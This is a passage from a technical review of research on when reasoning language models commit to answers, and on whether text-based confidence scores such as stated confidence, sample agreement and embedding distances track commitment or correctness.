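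Another experiment by Tikhonov and colleagues is more relevant when logits are unavailable. They gave Qwen3-32B's partial traces to gpt-oss-20b and forced it to answer. When the traces stopped just before the leap, gpt-oss-20b gave Qwen's final answer 45% of the time. Including the next passage raised this to 88%. The text therefore contained evidence of the decision that a different model could use, though the passages could be long and some may simply have stated the answer.

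That possibility affects any method that forces an answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, shows how strongly a written answer can affect the probabilities. In the study, a model answered a question, reasoned further and answered again with everything still in its context. After one round, the model was almost certain of its answer. On one dataset of questions about images, it also tended to be more confident when its trace mentioned the answer more often, even when the answer was wrong.

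A jump in probability may simply mark the sentence where the answer first appears. If so, the commitment boundary would often be easy to find in the text. A researcher could check this by counting how many boundary sentences contain the final answer.

### Gradual climbs and late stability

Commitment looks less sudden when measured in other ways. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 free continuations after each step and recorded how often they reached the trace's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

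A rise counted as sudden if one step accounted for at least half of it. Among wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, 59% followed a gradual rise and 24% a sudden one. In another 12%, the wrong answer was already the most likely result from the first step. With thinking off, 48% to 56% of the Qwen models' wrong answers followed a sudden rise, often at the very end.

Free continuations let the model finish its working, so their answers can shift earlier and more slowly than forced ones. The models and traces differ too. Du and colleagues used a much smaller thinking model than any that Scalena and colleagues tested, and left out its longest responses.

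A stricter definition moves commitment towards the end. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) places it at the first step from which every later forced answer is correct. If $A_j$ is 1 when the forced answer at step $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, commitment happens at

$$k^* = \min\{k : A_j = 1 \text{ for every } j \ge k\}$$

On arithmetic problems, 40% to 84% of traces met this condition only at the last step. The models could often give the correct answer before reasoning, but stopped giving it partway through.

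Suppose the forced answers to the clock question are 22, 22, 11, 22 and 22, where the third is 11 because the model has just worked out that the hands meet 11 times in 12 hours. This definition puts commitment at the fourth step. A person reading the trace might say that the model was never in doubt and was only interrupted in the middle of a calculation. The definition is therefore sensitive to the problem Wang and Zhu found, where forcing an answer returned an intermediate value.

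*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) compares traces that rely on a shortcut with traces that work the problem out. Confidence in the final answer was high from early on in the shortcut traces and rose more gradually in the others, so a single figure for where models commit would hide this difference.

### Text written after the decision

The text may also reveal a decision some time after the model has made it. *Reasoning Theater* tests this by applying three methods to the same traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The first is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activations. The second forces the model to answer. The third gives the partial trace to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which must name the option the model has settled on, or reply "N/A" if the text doesn't make this clear.

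On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the reader model caught up only later. On GPQA, all three methods improved together. The table shows the average difference between how fast the forced answers and the reader improved over the trace.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
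| gpt-oss-120b | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the two methods improved at the same speed, but their accuracy could still differ. Forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of the reader on GPQA too. The instructions also held the reader back by making it wait for a sign of commitment in the text instead of working out the answer itself. Part of the early lead on MMLU may also come from questions that the model could answer without reasoning.

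On MMLU, R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation about half as often per step in traces where the study's probe was at least 90% confident throughout as in other traces. The timing of these events was less informative. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction on MMLU but not on GPQA, and for gpt-oss-120b the order was reversed. This fits the evidence from the commitment boundary, where hedges are more informative about a trace as a whole than about any one step.

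### How much of the reasoning comes after commitment

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to measure the delay across nine open models and seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into token probabilities. At each step, they checked whether the probability of the correct answer was above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text so far. The two checks gave the same result on 61.9% of steps.

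They then sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. The most common type, 58.0% of the total, was steps where the internal probability hardly changed. They interpret these steps as reasoning written after the model had committed to an answer.

That interpretation is doubtful for many of the steps, because a probability can also stay flat at a low level, for example when the trace has mentioned the correct answer but the model doesn't yet favour it. The paper reports that 85% of these cases occurred without premature convergence, in which the internal signal settles at least two steps before the text gives the answer. The 58% therefore doesn't measure the share of reasoning that models write after deciding.

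Two experiments provide better evidence that many of these steps don't matter much. Replacing their text with unrelated text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at one of these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step, although this could be because these steps tend to come later.

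### Judges that mark commitments in the text

A language model can also look for commitments by reading the trace. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to mark answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. "Therefore, the answer is 22" counts, but "maybe it's 22" doesn't. By the researchers' own labels, 89% of the marked sentences were answer proposals.

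The analysis covered about 9,400 traces from three open 32-billion-parameter models. In 84% to 89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. The next word after a proposal in the middle of a trace was a backtracking word such as "Wait" at least half the time, compared with about 2% of the time or less after the last proposal.

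In most traces, the first proposal gives the final answer, and a reader can find it without logits. The model settled on the answer by that point at the latest, and may have favoured it before writing it down. A judge that misses some proposals could place the first one too late, and the 89% figure doesn't measure how many it misses.

When the model was asked for its confidence at each proposal, the confidence it stated only weakly predicted whether it would stop there. The rank correlation between stated confidence and stopping was 0.15 across all traces and 0.22 within a trace. The highest possible values were 0.59 and 0.57, respectively, because most proposals aren't the last one.

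Judges do worse when they have to decide which steps changed the outcome. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model twice suggests, in similar sentences, that it may have made an error. Its chance of reaching its final answer doesn't change the first time, but it rises from about 52% to 94% the second time, when the model finds a wrong sign in a coordinate.

In experiments, capable judge models beat a simple baseline at spotting important steps but fell well short of the best score that sampling noise allows. Training a judge for the task brought it close to that limit on traces with wrong answers, but not on traces with correct ones. A judge can find where a trace states its answer much more easily than it can find where the answer became likely.

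### Different kinds of trace

An early decision can show up late in the wording if the text states it some time after it forms. But the evidence for such a delay comes mostly from easy questions. On GPQA, the only dataset where the window sweep goes back more than two windows, the reader of R1's text improved about as fast as the forced answers did, so a delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

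The traces themselves probably account for more of the difference. In the embedding experiments, the prompt for Gemini and Claude included the instruction "Do not provide the final answer immediately." A model that follows this instruction will put its answer near the end, no matter when it reached that answer.

The replies were also short. At the prices Boubnovski Martell and colleagues list, ten GPQA traces cost 3.3 cents from Gemini and 9.1 cents from Claude, which pays for at most about 275 output tokens per Gemini trace and 550 per Claude trace. In the boundary experiments, gpt-oss-20b's GPQA traces had median lengths between 671 and 1,654 tokens, depending on how many intermediate wrong answers they contained. These traces were also raw reasoning, in which the model kept checking after it had found its answer, so their last 60 words serve a different purpose from the last 60 words of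 the Gemini and Claude replies.

The measurements also respond to different things. The boundary is where the answer's probability changes, and the steepest slope is where the text is closest to the correct option compared with its rivals. Once a trace has settled, every later passage can reflect the answer, and in some the answer will be clearer than in the sentence that settled it. "The hands meet 11 times in 12 hours, so double that" may decide the clock question, but "the hands coincide 22 times a day" is closer to the answer anchor. The late peak in the window sweep therefore shows where the answer is easiest to detect from embeddings, not when it was decided.

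### The missing test

Running text-only scores and logit measurements on the same traces would be the direct way to resolve the disagreement. The studies above did this for hedges, reader models and judges, but not for embedding distances, and the window sweep used hosted models whose logits are unavailable.

Researchers could test which part of a trace carries the signal with an open-weight reasoning model and a set of questions with hidden options. After each sentence, they would force an answer, read the probability of every option's full text, measure the embedding distance from the latest window to every option, and record hedges and judge-marked proposals. A trace of 40 sentences needs 41 forced answers, which is feasible for a few hundred questions. Free continuations take more compute but could be run on a sample of the traces to check that the forced answers don't just reflect unfinished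 calculations.

The test should keep the traces that Scalena and colleagues excluded, particularly those where the answer was settled before the first sentence and those that ended in a wrong answer. It also needs two simple baselines, one that places commitment at the same fraction of every trace and one that places it at the first sentence containing the final answer. If embeddings can't beat the second baseline, searching the text for the answer would work at least as well with less computation.

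The most informative comparison is between traces that end with the same answer but settle on it at different points. If the distance to the final answer falls below the distances to rival answers around the sentence where the probability jumps, a user could follow commitment through a trace from its text. If the distances separate only in the closing lines, whether the trace settled early or late, the embedding score reflects the conclusion and would miss earlier wavering.

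## Whether the scores track commitment or correctness

A confidence score of 0.9 can mean that an answer has a 90% chance of being right, or only that the model is firmly committed to it. Most benchmark results fit both readings because models usually commit more firmly to right answers than to wrong ones. But when nine in ten traces on the clock question end in the wrong answer, 24, a measure of commitment should be high and a measure of correctness should be low.

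A score computed from a model's text doesn't depend directly on the facts. Suppose a model names as minister someone who resigned last week. Its samples, wording and stated confidence are the same as before the resignation, but the answer is now wrong. A black-box score can therefore indicate correctness only through some regularity that links the model's behaviour to the facts, usually that models commit more firmly to correct answers.

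### Confidence and the decision to answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind asked whether a model's stated confidence predicts what it will do with an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The model first answers a question and then, in a separate call, rates how likely its answer is to be correct, without being told that a second stage will follow. In the second stage, it sees the question and its answer again and must either give the answer to a fictitious user or abstain.

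Each score gets two AUROCs on the same questions, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating the answers the model gave from those it withheld. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

On a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence predicted whether the model abstained (AUROC 0.79) better than whether its answer was correct (AUROC 0.56).

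Kumaran tested four models answering without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B) on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. For comparison, he used the probability each model gave to its chosen option, rescaled with a temperature fitted on separate questions.

| Score | Range of gaps | Median gap | Gaps above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labelled classes | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
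| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Token probability | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 | 2 of 8 |

The second row leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of its ratings were 100.

Token probability predicted the decision and correctness about equally well, except for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA, where it also had gaps of 0.14 and 0.10. It ranked answers by correctness better than the labelled classes did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

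The abstention prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and urged caution. When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gap for the labelled classes was still +0.16.

That swing also shows that Kumaran uses "commitment" in a different sense, to mean readiness to give a user an answer, which depends on how much caution the prompt requires. A model can be completely settled on 24 and still withhold it. The experiment links stated confidence to readiness to answer, but it doesn't measure whether the model would give the same answer again.

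### The threshold explanation

A simpler possible explanation for the gap is that the model estimates its chance of being right, states that estimate, and abstains when it falls below some threshold. Stated confidence would then predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. The estimate would determine whether the model abstains, but even if it were perfectly calibrated, answers given 70% confidence would be wrong 30% of the time.

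Kumaran recognises this and tries to rule it out with a residual analysis. For each model and dataset, he fits a line that predicts stated confidence $V$ from token-probability confidence $L$ and keeps what is left over:

$$\text{residual} = V - (\alpha + \beta L)$$

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component that tracks whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct. He uses token probability as a proxy for the evidence that the answer is right. If stated confidence were only a noisy reading of that evidence, he argues, the residual left after accounting for token probability would predict nothing. The residual of the labelled classes predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with 0.49. When he reversed the roles, the residual of token probability predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.63 and correctness with 0.69.

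A model that only estimates correctness badly and acts on the result can also show the pattern that Kumaran attributes to a separate decision component, because errors in its estimate affect when it abstains. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 50% chance of being right and half have 70%, and its estimates are 20 points too high or too low at random. The model states its estimate as its confidence and abstains when the estimate is below 40%. Its stated confidence then has an AUROC of 1 for abstention and only 0.55 for correctness. Subtracting the true chances from the stated confidence leaves the errors, which still have an AUROC of 0.83 for abstention and 0.50 for correctness.

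The analysis counts against one version of the threshold explanation, in which the errors, such as rounding, affect the stated number but not the decision.

Kumaran also stresses that the residual's AUROC for correctness sometimes fell below 0.5, to as low as 0.40, meaning that right answers tended to have lower residual confidence. Bunched scores alone can produce this reversal. If a model states nearly the same confidence every time, subtracting a multiple of $L$ leaves a residual that mostly ranks answers in the reverse order of $L$. Nearly all of Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100, and the residual's AUROC for correctness there was 0.215, close to 1 minus the 0.79 for token probability. Bunching lowers both of the residual's AUROCs, so it probably doesn't create the gap between them, but it does mean that the reversal is not good evidence against the threshold explanation.

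In the supplement, the residual of stated confidence did not predict abstention reliably better than the residual of token probability (mean AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.63, p = 0.23). The clear difference is that token probability carries information about correctness that stated confidence lacks.

### Reasoning models and internal activations

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B in thinking mode. He added hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, and from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model had access to its own trace both when it rated its answer and when it decided whether to give that answer. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16.

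Token probabilities were available for seven of these combinations, and their median gap was about −0.03. But token probabilities are a poor proxy for the evidence once a model has reasoned at length, and stated confidence was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in four of the seven. The residual analysis is therefore weaker here, as Kumaran acknowledges.

He also trained linear probes on Gemma 4's internal activations. At the token just after the answer, before the abstention prompt, one probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a second predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes used directions almost at right angles to each other. At the end of the question, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so much of the decision signal appears only after the model has answered.

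Kumaran then took the direction in the activations that separates high from low stated confidence and removed its overlap with the direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained.

These results are good evidence that stated confidence and the decision draw on a shared internal state, but weaker evidence of what that state represents. Gemma 4 computes its decision from the question and the answer without random sampling, so its activations should predict that decision well. Whether the answer is right depends partly on facts the model may not have. The probes would therefore differ in the same way if the shared state were a mistaken estimate of correctness.

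### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, measured commitment and correctness separately, which Kumaran's experiment doesn't do. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency is

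$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one option has all of it. If a model gives one of four options 90% and splits the rest evenly, its consistency is 0.69 whether that option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.90 in one case and 0.03 in the other.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. Yax and colleagues then trained each model, with a small probe on its activations, to predict its accuracy before answering. On held-out topics, the correlation rose to 0.73. The results for Qwen3.5-9B show that what the models learned depended on how similar those topics were to the training questions.

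| Training and test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, tested on new specialities | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, tested on similar problems | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, Qwen never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. Its actual accuracy was often far lower because it consistently chose the same wrong option.

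The other models showed the same pattern. Across all ten, the scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than their correlation with consistency on medicine and general science, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on medicine or science, the scores again tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. During training, the scores also began to track consistency before they tracked accuracy.

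Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model's activations reflect how concentrated its answers are on any question, even an unfamiliar one. To learn that it tends to be confidently wrong about a topic, the model needs examples marked right or wrong from that topic or a similar one. The same limit applies to an outsider who recalibrates a black-box score, so a correction fitted on arithmetic shouldn't be trusted on medicine. It is not yet known whether the split also appears in large models that reason before answering.

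### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

Agreement between samples estimates commitment directly, so it can detect errors only when the wrong answers vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that stay the same across samples. They call an error self-consistent if a model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing.

Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied across repeated samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore missed a larger share of the larger models' errors.

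Tan and colleagues then tested several scores across four models and two datasets, using sets of answers where the errors were all of one kind.

| Score | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
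| The same, with a second model's activations | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost entirely from its definition. When every sample agrees, the entropy is at or near its minimum, so a right answer can't score much better than a wrong one. The other rows are more informative because they show that some evidence of correctness remains even when agreement provides none.

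The second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. The method also works without access to the first model's logits or activations, because the second model needs only the text of the answer. In one test on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier using only the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one using Qwen's own activations. Training the classifier requires answers marked as correct or incorrect.

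Self-consistent errors put a ceiling on any agreement score. If a share $s$ of the wrong answers receive the highest possible score, a right answer can at best tie with them, and a tie counts as half. So

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

The ceiling can be low even for recent models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, measuring how consistent their answers were across reworded versions of each question. The models were right about nine times in ten. According to the summary in Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), 60% of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. About 47% of all errors therefore had the top consistency score, so the score's AUROC could not exceed 0.77. The two models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as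 often as they would by chance. A second model from another company catches some of these mistakes, but fewer than it would if the models' errors were independent.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar problem in 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. In 77% of its GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller rerun on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 was more committed than GPT-4.1-mini, with average agreement of 0.89 versus 0.82, but both were right 48% of the time. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that some of this commitment was to an option's position rather than its content.

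Agreement was a better guide to correctness when the model reasoned before answering. On GPQA, 39% of GPT-4.1-mini's high-agreement answers were wrong when it answered directly, compared with 28% when it reasoned step by step.

### Errors that some sample avoids

A wrong majority answer can hide two different situations. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues drew five traces per question and sorted the questions into three groups:

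- **Correct:** the most common answer is right.
- **Outvoted:** the most common answer is wrong, but at least one trace found the right one.
- **Never found:** no trace found the right answer.

The paper argues that a good confidence score should rate the outvoted and never-found groups equally low, since the answers in both groups are wrong. The table shows the probability that a never-found question scores lower than a question from another group, for three datasets and two models.

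| Score | Never found lower than correct | Never found lower than outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.48 to 0.61 | 0.06 to 0.20 |
| Embedding distances | 0.61 to 0.88 | 0.11 to 0.39 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 to 0.77 | 0.45 to 0.62 |

Vote share and embedding distances both rate the winning answer higher on never-found questions than on outvoted ones in most pairs. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues treat this as a basic limit of these scores, but for vote share it follows partly from how the groups are defined. The winning answer can have all five votes on a never-found question but at most four on an outvoted one, because at least one trace disagreed. On MedQA, its average lead over the runner-up was 0.97 of the votes for correct questions, 0.79 for never-found ones and 0.33 for outvoted ones, where the lead can't exceed 0.60. The embedding score averages its distances over several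 traces, so disagreement lowers it too.

How a score ranks two groups of wrong answers against each other also has no effect on its AUROC for correctness. For a user deciding which answers to trust, separating wrong answers from correct ones matters more, and vote share does this at close to chance. Stated confidence does better, so it carries some information about correctness that vote share doesn't. This is compatible with Kumaran's results, in which stated confidence predicted correctness weakly but better than chance.

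"Never found" is also an imprecise label with only five traces. A model that gives the right answer one time in five will miss it in all five traces on about a third of questions. Other questions may be in the wrong group because the anchors, which another model wrote, didn't distinguish the options well.

### When the majority is wrong

If a model's most common answer is wrong, majority voting lowers its accuracy. Suppose a model answers the clock question correctly with 22 in 30% of traces, and incorrectly with 24 in 45% and 23 in the rest. A single trace is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote over 64 traces is right less than 10% of the time.

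Bahuguna tested voting over 64 samples with two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on some questions.

Voting does harm on most questions mainly because the test was hard for these models. The vote was wrong about 63% of the time for Qwen and 69% for Llama, and a wrong vote nearly always does harm unless the model never gives the right answer.

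What matters more for confidence is whether agreement could identify the questions on which the vote was right.

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen, vote correct | Llama, vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Qwen was noticeably more accurate only in the highest agreement band, where almost half its answers were still wrong. Llama's agreement had no visible relationship with correctness, although its top band contains only 35 questions and the model was barely better than guessing overall.

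Bahuguna also measured the gap in log-probability between the option letter Qwen finally wrote and the next option. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the median gap was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. Across the whole test, a gap above 10 nats was somewhat more common in right samples than in wrong ones (82.0% and 76.2%), but there was no detectable difference between right and wrong samples for the same question. Each trace was firmly committed by the time it answered, even when samples for the same question disagreed, so token probabilities couldn't show which trace was right.

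This qualifies Kumaran's favourable result for token probabilities. His models didn't reason and gave one answer per question, so his AUROCs show only that token probability separates questions a model gets right from questions it gets wrong. Prefix consistency did separate right and wrong answers to the same question in experiments by Iwase and colleagues, perhaps because it uses earlier parts of the trace instead of the last token.

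### Which uses need which reading

A score used to decide when to abstain needs to track correctness. Knowing that a model would repeat the same mistake doesn't help a clinic that withholds doubtful diagnoses. The clinic should calibrate any score on marked answers from cases like its own, since Yax and colleagues' results suggest that a correction learned elsewhere may not carry over. It should also look for evidence from outside the model's samples, such as a different model's answer or a laboratory test.

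Commitment is the right thing to measure when studying how answers form, deciding when a reasoning trace can stop without changing its answer, or predicting a model's answer if the question is asked again. For these purposes, observing a firm commitment is equally useful whether the answer is right or wrong.

Someone deciding whether to use more computation needs to estimate both commitment and correctness. Low agreement among samples suggests that further reasoning or sampling could change the answer, while high agreement on an answer that looks doubtful for other reasons suggests that more samples from the same model wouldn't help.

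### An experiment to separate them

Traces that end in a wrong answer offer the clearest test. Researchers could cut each trace at several points and, at each cut, use free continuations and fresh runs to measure how much the reasoning so far has raised the chance of the trace's final answer. They would also compute every text-only score for that answer at each cut. A score that tracks commitment should rise as the model commits to the wrong answer, while one that tracks correctness should stay low.

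Iwase and colleagues found that wrong answers to AIME problems came back much more often when the reasoning was cut later, so the change in commitment should be large enough to detect. Comparing right and wrong answers that come back equally often would then show how much information about correctness a score carries beyond commitment. Commitment and the scores have to be computed from separate samples, or vote share would match commitment partly because both came from the same answers.

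This would not settle the dispute over the threshold explanation, because a mistaken estimate of correctness would also rise as the reasoning converged on a wrong answer. To settle it, researchers could tell the model, before asking for its confidence in a fixed answer, either that a wrong answer would do serious harm or that it would have no consequences. An estimate of correctness should be the same in both cases, while readiness to answer should fall when the stakes are high. Kumaran varied the warning only in the abstention prompt, which came after the model had stated its confidence, so we can't tell from his data which of the two stated confidence follows.

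## What each signal adds at equal cost

Generating reasoning traces takes nearly all of the compute needed for a score, whether the score tracks commitment or correctness. Once a model has written a trace, stating a confidence takes only a few more tokens, and embedding the text takes even less compute. A useful comparison therefore gives each score the same number of traces.

### One to eight samples

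Del and colleagues made this comparison with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in other sciences (including health and economics) and six in the humanities (including law and business). For each question they generated ten traces, each ending in an answer and a stated confidence. They then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of the ten at random and scored the most common answer by agreement, by stated confidence and by a plain average of the two:

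$$\text{combined} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar v$$

Here $c$ is the self-consistency score and $\bar v$ is the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the winning answer. If two samples both answer 22 and state 90% and 80% confidence, the combined score is 0.925. If one answers 22 and the other 24, the software picks one at random. If the chosen answer has a stated confidence of 95%, its combined score is 0.725.

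| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 2 samples | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

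These AUROCs are averages over tasks and models. In all three fields, the combined score from two samples beats either single score from eight samples. This also holds for 14 of the 17 tasks, and on the other three (AIME, law and GPQA) the combined score is lower by at most 0.014.

Taking eight samples instead of one also raised accuracy by about two percentage points in each field, a gain that AUROC doesn't measure. Two samples don't bring this gain, because two votes either agree or tie.

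### Why two samples go so far

With two samples, agreement takes only two values, so most answers tie. Its AUROC on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions was 0.661. By the formula given earlier for prefix consistency, the second sample repeated right answers about 32 percentage points more often than wrong ones. That is useful, but agreement can't rank the many answers on which both samples agree.

Stated confidence breaks those ties. A disagreement lowers the combined score by 0.25, as much as a 50-point drop in stated confidence would. Since models rarely use the bottom half of the confidence scale, the combined score mostly sorts answers by whether the samples agree and then by stated confidence. This is probably why Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC with any weighting that kept both signals.

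They also found that the rank correlation between agreement and stated confidence starts low and rises with the number of samples. They suggest that the two signals capture different information when there are few samples and converge as more are added. Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern, because an agreement score based on two samples is too coarse to correlate strongly with stated confidence.

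Drawing a second sample also worked better than asking the model to judge its own answer. Del and colleagues had the model reread its full trace as a judge and rate the answer, which takes another pass of reasoning. On the same tasks, the best judge prompt in each field had an AUROC 0.03 to 0.10 below that of the combined score from two samples. The prompt that told the judge to look for hedging and self-correction did worst in every field.

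Other studies give the combination more cautious support. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods on four models and four datasets, using five samples for methods that needed them. No method was best in every condition, but those that combined several signals did well in most. One of these, BSDetector, gives agreement a weight of 0.7 and the model's own verdict on its answer (correct, incorrect or not sure) a weight of 0.3. Another, DiNCo, first asks how confident the model is in rival answers. If the model states 90% confidence in both its answer, 22, and a rival, 24, DiNCo cuts the confidence in 22 to about 50% before averaging it with agreement.

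Ding found no gain from combining signals for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.30 for the average of several signals' ranks. The intervals were very wide, and stated confidence was available for only 39 of the questions. The agreement scores came from 50 samples per question, which leaves far fewer ties for other signals to break.

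### AIME and law

Del and colleagues write that agreement doesn't overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples. This is true of each field's average but not of every task. With eight samples, agreement scored higher on AIME (0.900 to 0.817) and law (0.668 to 0.594), and higher by less than 0.01 on physics and engineering.

The AIME result is fragile. It comes from gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whereas DeepSeek-R1-8B's stated confidence was better than its agreement. A single sample from gpt-oss-20b was right on 96% of the 60 problems, so its AUROC is estimated from only two or three errors. The prompt may also explain the result, since Del and colleagues report that a simpler request for confidence did substantially better on AIME.

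Those 60 problems also count for a third of the mathematics average. Without them, stated confidence scores 0.737 with one sample and 0.812 with eight, while the combined signal scores 0.816 with two. The gain from adding a second sample and combining the signals falls from 0.129 to 0.079, not far above the 0.064 in the other two fields. Much of the larger gain in mathematics therefore comes from AIME, although Del and colleagues suggest that the signals combine best in mathematics because reasoning models train mostly on it.

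The law result is firmer because it rests on 1,101 questions and holds for all three models. The models were right less than half the time with one sample, and averaging more stated confidences barely helped. Perhaps a legal argument can look complete whichever option it supports, so the model finds little reason for doubt in the trace. Different samples may still support different options, and measuring agreement detects this.

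### Adding distances and coverage

In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues combine three signals, which they call geometry, verbalisation and coverage. Geometry is the embedding distances from a trace to the candidate answers, plus two measures of how the votes were spread. Verbalisation is the model's stated confidence. Coverage is whether a second model includes the correct answer when asked to list possible ones. A logistic regression turns each signal into a score, and another regression combines the three scores.

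With four traces, this fusion had a higher AUROC than the vote share from eight in all six settings tested (MedQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The median gain was 0.075. The largest was 0.091, for Gemini on MedQA (95% interval 0.035 to 0.152), and in two settings the interval included zero. With E5-large-v2 in place of Google's embedding model, the fusion still had the higher AUROC in all six settings, but the median gain fell to 0.035.

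### Coverage depends on the correct answer

Coverage is the fraction of candidate lists that contain the benchmark's correct answer. A proposer model writes three lists at different temperatures, and a judge model, GPT-5 mini, checks each one for that answer. Suppose the lists for the clock question are "24, 22, 12", "24, 23" and "24, 12". The correct answer, 22, is in one of the three lists, so coverage is about 0.33.

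This check requires knowing that the answer is 22, so it can't give a confidence score to a user who needs one. The paper describes coverage as a measure of question difficulty and doesn't list this as a limitation, but the procedure it describes almost certainly requires the correct answer. The judge decides whether a candidate is equivalent to the correct answer. A robustness test reruns the judge on stored pairs of a correct answer and a candidate list, and a spot-check compares the judge's labels with a text search for the correct answer.

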